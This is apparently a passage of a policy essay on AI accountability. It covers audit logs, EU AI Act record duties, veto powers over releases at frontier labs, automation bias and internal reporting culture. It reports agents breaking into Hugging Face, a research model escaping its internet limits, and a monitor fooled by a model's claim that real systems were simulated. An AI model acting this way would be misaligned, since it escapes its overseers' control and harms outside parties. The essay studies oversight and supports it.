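In the 1950s the Australian scientist David Warren, who had helped investigate unexplained crashes of the Comet airliner, proposed a device that would record the instruments and the pilots' voices and survive a crash. Flight recorders run without anyone deciding to switch them on, and investigators who do not work for the airline read them. How long the records last also matters. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, the voice recorder, which kept only two hours of sound, recorded over the crew's conversation because nobody switched it off in time.

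*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by Google employees, adapts audit practices from fields such as aerospace and medicine so that a company can examine an AI system before launching it. Auditors first ask what the system is for and whom it might harm (scoping), then find out who built each part (mapping), gather the records (collecting documents), try to make the system fail (testing), and compare the results with the company's declared principles (reflection). Each step produces documents, so a later reader can follow the reasoning as well as the result.

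The EU's AI Act will require some of these records. Under Article 12, "high-risk" systems, such as software for sorting job applicants, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The article leaves most of the logs' contents open, except for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates.

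The EU Code of Practice covers frontier models, which those articles do not cover as such, and it sets longer retention periods. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, and technical documentation, including descriptions of evaluations, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. They also promise to track the key decisions in how they manage systemic risk, which is close to keeping a decision record.

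The six months in Article 19 would be too short for the incidents at Anthropic. In August 2026 the company found a fourth incident, which had happened in January, and if it had kept its transcripts for only six months, it might already have deleted the evidence. Storage is cheap compared with training a model, so privacy is a better argument than cost for deleting logs early, since logs of public use contain people's conversations. Records of internal tests contain far fewer of these conversations, so companies have less reason to delete those records.

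### Finding six runs among 141,006

Anthropic had kept its transcripts, but nobody had read them with this problem in mind. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified the first three incidents. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been available for up to three months before anyone had a reason to look for it.

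Auditors often check a random sample instead of everything, which would probably have failed here. The three incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation. A sample of 10,000 runs has about a 7.1% chance of including any particular run, so the auditors would have had about a 36% chance (1 − 0.929<sup>6</sup>) of including at least one of the six. If each incident had involved only one run, the chance would have been about 20%. For a 95% chance of including at least one of the six, the auditors would have needed to read roughly 55,000 runs, and they would also have had to recognise it.

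Sampling works well for common faults. If one run in a hundred had gone wrong, a sample of 500 would almost certainly have included several. To find rare and serious events, a company has to search every run, and no team of people can do that by reading.

Anthropic's full search of the transcripts, which used AI agents, missed a set from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling files for the outside evaluator METR, and it contained the fourth incident. The outside review helped before the reviewers had read anything, because someone had to list the files to send. A log therefore needs an index of all the runs and where their records are, so that people can tell whether a search has covered everything.

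Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 85 working years, and a minute is probably too little for runs that lasted up to 34 hours. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a reviewer that caught only half of all incidents would have a one-in-sixteen chance of catching all four.

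An AI reader may also share the weaknesses of the model whose records it reads. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. They would have caught the other incidents in the test but missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw only the results of individual actions, without what led up to them, were much more likely to recognise a real system. It may therefore help to give one reader only the actions and network records. The company could also hide transcripts of known incidents among the others to estimate how many incidents its readers miss.

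Timing also matters. In one case that Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. That is far better than three months, but still a long time for an agent working at machine speed.

### What METR noticed

Careful outsiders can also notice what a company's own staff have missed or played down. Anthropic's Risk Reports are in effect long decision records that set out the evidence that its models are safe enough to use. METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research. Some of the evidence came from a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which can matter when the sample is small. METR agreed with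 the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since, but thought the report did not establish it.

The public and private versions of a report can also leave readers with different impressions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, includes a section on the scope of those redactions and Claude's review of the risk assessment, which covers Claude models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version to write METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of its safeguards. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

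The reviewers read the internal report but not the logs behind it, which limited their review. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, but it made no redactions, and their conclusions did not change.

A similar gap appeared in November over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public report put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the company had passed two. The public sentence was consistent with the estimate but left out the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had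 already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had much better access for this second review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to take METR's word for much of it.

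Some secrecy is legitimate, since a detailed account of a company's monitoring would help anyone trying to evade it. METR's terms deal with this fairly well because they let METR disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depends on the redacted material. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar rule for decision records, under which a company may withhold a record's contents for a stated reason and period but may never hide that the record exists.

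### Auditing as ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing can turn into a "ritual of verification". As Mökander summarises him, financial auditors look for fraud, but their main function is to produce comfort. An auditor can check that a procedure exists much more easily than that it works, so companies learn to produce procedures that are easy to check. Kroll and colleagues see the same danger in AI and class much auditing and documentation of models as rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk.

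The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had not asked a bank in Singapore directly about money supposedly held there, and had relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. EY's file presumably looked complete even without the bank's confirmation. Someone auditing an AI company could make the same mistake by accepting the company's summary of its logs.

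Mökander draws a more hopeful lesson from Power, which is that regular, open procedures can help parties with competing interests trust one another. But that trust is useful only if the audits would have found any serious problems.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, is partly an attempt to prevent audits from becoming a "checkbox exercise". It proposes that auditors choose their own tests and criteria instead of confirming the company's. Their findings would lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, for instance after a major change to the model. Companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report even if the public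 saw only a summary.

The proposal also has four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an audit could establish. At the first level, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. The second requires more access to confidential information and a view of the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach this level soon. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

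This answers part of Power's objection. A label stating that the auditors relied on the company's own records gives less reassurance than a plain certificate, as it should. The scheme could still decay if companies treated a level as a marketing tool and auditors competed to make it easy to obtain. Companies would probably pay for many of the audits, although Brundage and colleagues want to explore other ways of funding them. Several of the contributors also work for organisations that already assess AI systems and might gain business from the scheme. Nobody has yet tried the full scheme, so the evidence for it comes mainly from other industries, where auditing has a mixed record.

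One way to judge a real audit is to ask what changed because of it. After reviewing the February report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so that audit probably improved a document. An audit that delayed a launch or closed a gap in monitoring would be stronger evidence against Power, and a company could publish such cases even when it has to keep the logs secret.

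## Can a human veto over catastrophic decisions hold?

An audit can delay a launch only if someone with the power to stop the launch acts on it. An adviser lacks that power and has to persuade whoever is in charge. Morton Thiokol's engineers advised against launching the Challenger, and their managers reversed the recommendation the same evening. Someone with a veto can refuse, and the people who want to go ahead then have to persuade them. Much of what companies and governments call human control lies between advice and a veto, and which it is closer to depends on the details.

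### The parts of a veto

A veto has seven parts. The table gives a weak and a strong version of each for the invented launch case, in which a model scored 66% and then 73% on a biology test with a 70% threshold.

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Public releases | Releases, large training runs, internal use, and agents' access to live systems |
| Trigger | "Serious concerns" | Any score within five points of the threshold, or any result nobody can explain |
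| Holder | A committee that meets once a month | A named head of safety and a named deputy |
| Information and time | The release manager's summary, the evening before launch | Every result, directly from the evaluators, at least a week before launch |
| If the holder stays silent | The launch goes ahead | The launch waits |
| Override | The chief executive, in private | Only the board, with written reasons |
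| Dismissal | The chief executive, at any time | Only directors who do not work for the company |

A veto can fail because of one weak safeguard, even if the others are strong. A head of safety whom nobody can overrule still can't stop a launch if she hears about the 73% only afterwards. If the chief executive can dismiss her, fear of losing her job may lead her to judge the evidence less alarming than she otherwise would. Somebody has to be able to override her, because she may be wrong or unreasonable, but if the chief executive can do so in private, she is in practice only an adviser.

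When the person holding the veto is ill, busy or confused, requiring their approval is safer than allowing a veto, because the decision can't go ahead if they say nothing. But requiring approval takes more of their attention, so a company would do better to require it for the few irreversible decisions and allow a veto over the rest.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI has both an advisory body, the Safety Advisory Group, and a body that can stop a release. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

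The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. That October, the company reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The original nonprofit controls it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions before letting the plan go ahead.

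The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a safety committee that belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. In the launch case, such a committee could stop the model without first settling which score counts. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

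Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that it had delayed others by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, welcomes this testimony but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in. The two delays are good evidence that the veto is real, but they do not show whether it would hold in a dispute over a product that the company's revenue for the year depended on.

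The veto explicitly applies to releases, but the conditions cover training and internal tests only through a general power to oversee development. The break-in at Hugging Face came from an internal evaluation. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to that evaluation on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later, before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee heard about any of this in time.

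The committee consists of part-time directors and has no known staff of its own. As of September 2026, Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, although the conditions required a second within a year of the restructuring. The committee may therefore have to overrule most of the people who can replace it.

### Release approval at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

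Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. Read literally, the policy let the officer block a release by withholding agreement, but the officer worked for the chief executive. The two had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but neither body had an explicit vote on the release. The trust's main power is to choose directors, which is too slow to stop an imminent release.

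Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 sets a better default. A model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels can go on general release only after an appropriate governance body judges its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. However, the framework does not name the people who make this judgement or say who can overrule them.

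Committees like OpenAI's may become more common. *The AI control gap* (Vellante, 2026) reports that the White House accord of September 2026 includes oversight by an independent committee of each company's board, though no public authority can enforce it.

### The pauses of 2026

Several outlets reported that OpenAI paused a training run in August 2026, and the company has confirmed it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security, and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI may have postponed the largest run before it began, though Not For Private Gain writes that it restarted on 28 August.

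It was one of several pauses that summer. In July, OpenAI suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had not covered, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). In September, OpenAI paused work again after a research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that this pause covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools, and that OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved.

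These pauses show that a frontier AI company can halt expensive work. They are weaker evidence that a veto would hold, because as far as outsiders know, managers were stopping their own projects. OpenAI's August announcement named no individual decision-maker and gave the board committee no role. Most of the pauses also followed serious incidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs pacing that others can predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

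One of OpenAI's August changes improves the rule about silence. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are now expected to pause the activity. The automatic shutdown that supports this rule failed during the September escape. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a newer system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and also if the system itself breaks down. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides, which can take much longer.

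A company can also change the trigger. OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the "Critical" level of capability, since the framework did not yet specify safeguards for such a model. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. The framework still dated from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a revision was under way.

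*Not For Private Gain* argues that OpenAI was improvising safeguards for Astra just as it needed them. OpenAI could reply that nobody can specify good safeguards for a kind of model they have never seen. Even so, anyone who wanted to stop Astra had no agreed standard to point to. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. People who want to train a model would then have to show that training it is safe, although OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

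### Article 14, nuclear weapons and Microsoft's draft

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems such as hiring software, not frontier models as such. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and interrupt them with a stop button or similar control. Another article requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A recruiter could therefore reject the software's ranking of candidates but could not stop the developer from releasing a worse version.

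Governments have agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons but have said little about the details. A US defence law signed in December 2024 states that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons requires positive human action. A month earlier, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement was not a treaty and included no means of checking compliance. Both texts cover human control over machines, and neither gives one person a veto over another. The US president can order a strike without anyone else's agreement, though officers may refuse an order they believe is illegal.

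A human in the chain can still prevent a disaster. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system warned of five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to assess the warning, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and reported a false alarm. He was right, but another officer might have passed the warning on.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. As Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise it, the models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. These rules are useful because a veto needs a machine that will stop when told to, but they don't settle who is able to shut a model down or who decides to do so. THE Journal reported in September that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in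 training.

The table compares the six versions.

| Version | Who can stop what | If nobody acts | Who can overrule or replace them | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's committee | Directors of the nonprofit can stop releases | Unclear, because the exact scope of its approval right is unpublished | The nonprofit's board | Two formal delays |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | The chief executive and scaling officer can stop releases | The release waits | The board | No published refusals |
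| Google DeepMind's framework | An unnamed governance body can stop some releases | The release waits | Unpublished | No published refusals |
| Article 14 | An overseer can reject an output or interrupt the system | The output stands | The overseer's employer | Does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest |
| US nuclear policy | The president can withhold an order to launch | No launch | Nobody else can order a launch | No known test involving AI |
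| Microsoft's draft | Unnamed people can stop a model | The model continues | Unspecified | Draft only |

### How well people supervise machines

Article 14 is based on the assumption that a person who can override a machine will usually do so when the machine is wrong. Psychologists have found that people often trust the machine instead, a tendency called automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight and gave some of the students an automated aid. When the aid failed to point out a problem, the students using it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid.

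Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by AI. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists a set of mammograms with suggested classifications that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

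Experiments with language models have given similar results. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave business consultants a problem they had designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. About 84% of those working without AI solved it, compared with 60 to 70% of those using GPT-4. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had taken a course on using AI, but those who saw advice from a language model with deliberate errors in half of the cases still scored only about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for those who saw advice without the errors.

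The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* describes a more encouraging study of over 32,000 scans. The radiologists rejected an AI tool's answer on only about one scan in fifty and were right in almost 90% of those cases, correcting several hundred mistakes. But the 90% figure covers only cases where they disagreed with the tool, so it does not measure how often they accepted a wrong answer, which is the mistake that automation bias causes.

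Most of these experiments test quick judgements by one person, whereas a release decision may take days and involve many colleagues. But the bias is likely to matter more as AI prepares more of the evidence. Anthropic used Claude to review millions of transcripts, which no human team could have read. A head of safety who receives only a fluent summary of such a review is in much the same position as the doctors in Pakistan.

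Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also thought the policies do harm, because they make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies blame overseers for failures they had little power to prevent. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. An AI company could test its own veto in the same way by giving the veto holder old cases, some with serious faults hidden in them, and counting how many of the faulty ones the holder stops.

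### Toyota's cord and the right to stop work

Factories have decades of experience with letting workers stop production. At Toyota, any worker can pull a cord beside the assembly line to report a problem, and Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that nobody may punish them for it. A pull usually summons a team leader while the line keeps moving to the end of that worker's section. The line then halts unless the two of them have fixed the problem and the leader cancels the stop. In Kazuhiro Mishina's Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's plant in Kentucky (1992), only about one pull in twelve stopped the line. Workers can therefore pull the cord when they are merely unsure.

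Workers who have a cord may not pull it. In 2007 Steve Schifferes of the BBC reported that workers at the Kentucky plant pulled theirs 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled theirs twice a week. He attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. The plants may differ in other ways, but Ford's is unlikely to have had only a thousandth as many problems to report.

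Oil, energy and construction companies often give all their workers "stop-work authority", the right to halt any job that looks unsafe. Staff on the Deepwater Horizon had it, but it could not help while those in charge misread the pressure test. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, a 2018 study by David Weber and colleagues, examined what helps and hinders people in using this right and found that formal permission did not remove the pressure to keep going.

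There is little trial evidence that stop-work authority alone prevents accidents. Infections fell sharply in the Michigan units where nurses could stop a doctor, but those units introduced several other measures at the same time.

### Two illustrative calculations

A successful stop needs detection, judgement, authority and time. Suppose, for illustration, that someone detects a serious problem with a probability of 0.8, judges it correctly with a probability of 0.7, has the authority to act with a probability of 0.8, and still has time with a probability of 0.9. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance of a stop is then

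0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.40

No single step looks especially bad, yet the company fails to stop more than half of its serious problems. Giving the veto holder perfect authority would raise the chance of stopping a serious problem only to about 0.50. At OpenAI in June, staff detected the suspicious activity but misjudged it, so a stronger veto might have changed nothing. In September, the shutdown failed even though the alarm had worked.

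The second calculation concerns false alarms. Suppose, again for illustration, that 1 decision in 200 is catastrophic, and that the veto holder stops 90% of the catastrophic decisions and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 2,000 decisions, the holder stops 9 of the 10 catastrophic ones and 199 of the 1,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the 208 stops, or about 4%, are warranted.

This holder is quite good at the job, but colleagues see someone whose stops are wrong about 24 times out of 25. The record may look even worse, because nobody sees the disasters that a stop prevented. After a dozen cancelled launches, the sales team will want a more "reasonable" head of safety, and the holder may start letting doubtful cases through. Suppose the holder grows more reluctant, so that false alarms fall to 1% but only half of the catastrophic decisions are caught. About 20% of stops are now warranted, so the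 record looks much better, but five catastrophic decisions go ahead instead of one.

A company should therefore judge each stop by the evidence available at the time, not by the veto holder's success rate. It can also keep the first stop short, as Toyota does, and extend it only if a second, independent check agrees. If the second check were as accurate as the first, about 29% of the stops upheld by both would be warranted, and most needless stops would last only as long as the second check took. But the two checks together would catch only 81% of catastrophic decisions, so the company would have to decide whether reducing needless disruption justified missing more of them.

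### An outside supervisor

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving part of the veto to an independent team placed inside each company. The team would have the same access as an employee and could halt training runs above a set amount of computing power, the release of models above a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment. A pooled fund would pay the team, so that no company paid its own supervisor.

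The supervisor would first raise a concern with a named senior person at the company, then with the board, and then with an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the veto would not report to the chief executive. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company, but Rosenbacke and colleagues regard evaluators who cannot stop anything as only auditors.

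The proposal specifies more parts of a veto than any existing version, and it covers training as well as release. A later rulebook would add a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, a fast appeal for the company, and publication of every override. The supervisor would also have to record decisions not to act, which would make it harder to leave a serious warning unaddressed for years.

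The arrangement could begin with a contract, before any law required it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it to the New York clearing house, an association of banks that, before the United States had a central bank, examined its members and could suspend or expel them. But an expelled bank lost a service it needed, whereas an AI company that left the contract would currently lose little. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could make supervision a condition of doing business. They accept that even this would bind only companies willing to cooperate, and that lasting oversight would need a law.

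### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish how long each new generation of model took to build, from the start of training until it was ready for release. Companies would also publish how long an independent team with full access needed to complete a review whose contents the team had fixed in advance. Review need not be faster than building, but comparing the two times should reveal what they call review debt, meaning serious questions about one model that remain open when the company trains or releases the next.

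Suppose a company finishes a model every three months, but its only review team needs four months to review each one. The first review ends four months after its model is ready. The fourth ends seven months after its model is ready, by which time the company has built two newer ones. A second team would solve this, and publishing these figures would at least make the need for one obvious.

The company would also state in advance which checks it must finish before the next step. A supervisor would verify this and keep both clocks, since the company could otherwise start the building clock late or declare a review finished early. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to game the numbers as soon as they matter. The numbers also don't measure the quality of a review, which need not depend on how long it takes. They would still be easy to publish, and a company could start without waiting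 for its rivals.

### Cost, capture and rivals who do not stop

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and says that its tighter security has caused great cost and delay. A strong veto would add to this burden. In the example above, the holder made 22 needless stops for every catastrophic decision prevented. At a week each, those stops would add about five months of delay, which is well worth accepting if the alternative is mass harm. The list of "catastrophic" decisions has to stay short, because that much delay would not be justified to prevent a decision that was merely embarrassing to the company.

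Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that good oversight could pay for itself, because a hospital or bank can use a system sooner if it can show who checked the system and who could have stopped it. They admit this works only if customers ask for that evidence. Otherwise, the first company to act pays for oversight and gets nothing in return.

Capture is harder to prevent. A supervisor depends on the company for access and often for the expertise to understand what it sees, and many of the people who could do the job have worked for an AI company or hope to. Fixed terms and a waiting period before moving between the supervisor and an AI company would help, but Rosenbacke and colleagues do not think any rule can make a supervisor fully independent. A supervisor may also stop too much if people would blame it for a disaster but not for a delay, so the company needs its right of appeal.

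A veto at one company also does not bind its competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI tells the public, and that its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. Someone trying to stop a release at OpenAI could therefore find that the company had relaxed its requirements because of a rival's decision.

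Rosenbacke and colleagues would let the supervisor stop training and releases only once an agreed number of companies had joined, to avoid penalising the first to sign. Acting together has some support. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. But companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, and TechSpot reports that the executives' public support for a slowdown has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

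What a single company's veto can achieve depends on the harm. If the company's own agents are about to break out of a test, stopping them prevents the breakout whatever its rivals do. But if the danger is that criminals will soon be able to buy a model that finds security flaws, one company's refusal to sell may only delay this until the next developer catches up. A delay of a few months could still be valuable if software companies used it to fix the flaws, but the company that held back would bear most of the cost.

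## Are warnings raised and acted on inside AI companies?

A head of safety with a strong veto still depends on colleagues to tell her what is wrong. In the invented launch case, the evaluator who got the score of 73% has to decide whether to mention it two days before the launch. If he does, somebody has to understand what it means and act on it. A company can fail at either point, and encouraging people to speak does little good if nobody acts on what they say.

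### Why people keep quiet

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85% recalled at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. Many feared looking like troublemakers, and others expected that speaking up would change nothing.

The American management scholar Amy Edmondson uses the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or contradicting the boss. In her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety asked for help and discussed their errors more often, and teams that did so tended to perform better. The study was correlational, so success may also have made some teams feel safer.

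Edmondson had earlier studied drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected the best-led units to make the fewest errors, but they recorded the most. A colleague who did not know the survey results then visited the units and found that they differed greatly in how openly nurses talked about mistakes. The well-led units were probably reporting more of their errors rather than making more.

Suppose one AI team has 50 safety problems in a year and reports 10% of them, while another has 20 and reports 60%. The first team files 5 reports and the second files 12. A manager who rewarded low report counts would favour the team with 45 unreported problems over the team with 8.

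Psychological safety also has limited reach. An evaluator may trust everyone on his team and still fear the vice-president who wants the launch. And a team can discuss a problem frankly without telling anyone outside it.

### Mistakes, shortcuts and recklessness

People are more likely to report their own mistakes if they know they will not lose their jobs for it. But a company cannot promise never to punish anyone, because some conduct deserves it. "Just culture", an idea that the psychologist James Reason and the safety consultant David Marx helped to develop, is an attempt to decide fairly which conduct to punish.

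Marx distinguishes three kinds of conduct. Suppose the score of 73% never reaches the head of safety. If the evaluator saved it in the wrong folder, that is human error, and the company should console him and fix the filing system. If he left it out because his team always reports only the standard test, he took a shortcut that had come to seem normal, and his manager should coach him and ask why the whole team does it. If he deleted the score to protect the launch, he was reckless or worse, and the company should discipline him. A company that judged only by results would treat all three cases alike, because the result is the same in each.

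James Reason suggests asking whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing the individual achieves little, because the next person will probably do it too.

Denmark offers some evidence that such protection matters. Its air traffic controllers used to risk punishment for reporting their own mistakes. In 2001 a new law made their reports confidential and protected those who filed them, except in cases such as gross negligence. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Most of the increase must have come from controllers reporting mistakes they would previously have kept to themselves.

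The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects that the line between error and recklessness does not exist until somebody draws it, so it matters who draws it. At an AI company, that person is usually a manager, who may have ignored the same warning or set the deadline that made the shortcut attractive.

### Aviation reports and company hotlines

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

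The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has collected the reports instead since 1976. It removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, it involved no crime or accident, and the person has no other recent violation.

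Pilots, controllers and others have sent NASA more than two million reports, which it uses to issue alerts about hazards such as confusing charts. This is strong evidence that people will report problems if the organisation collecting the reports cannot punish them. It is weaker evidence that reporting prevents crashes, since flying became safer for many reasons. The reports are also voluntary, so they cannot establish how common a problem is.

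An AI version of aviation's incident reporting system could let companies learn from one another's near misses before an accident. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, where thousands of pilots could have filed a given report of a misread chart. A report about an unreleased model's odd behaviour might be traceable to a team of six.

Company hotlines are closer to what AI companies already have. Accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained more than a million internal reports from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for many large companies. In a 2018 article, they reported that companies with hotline use one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. The full study appeared in 2020.

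On average, then, a busy hotline is probably not a sign of trouble. But the study doesn't establish that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because a well-run company may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. Many of the reports concerned matters such as harassment or accounting, which managers know how to investigate. An engineer who reports that a model "seems to be hiding something" gives them much less information to work with.

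### Exit agreements and published policies

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company dropped the terms and released former staff from them.

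The same month, Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of the OpenAI team working on how to control future, more powerful systems, and the company dissolved the team. The Next Web quotes him as writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI has since disbanded two more teams that did related work, one in October 2024 and one in February 2026.

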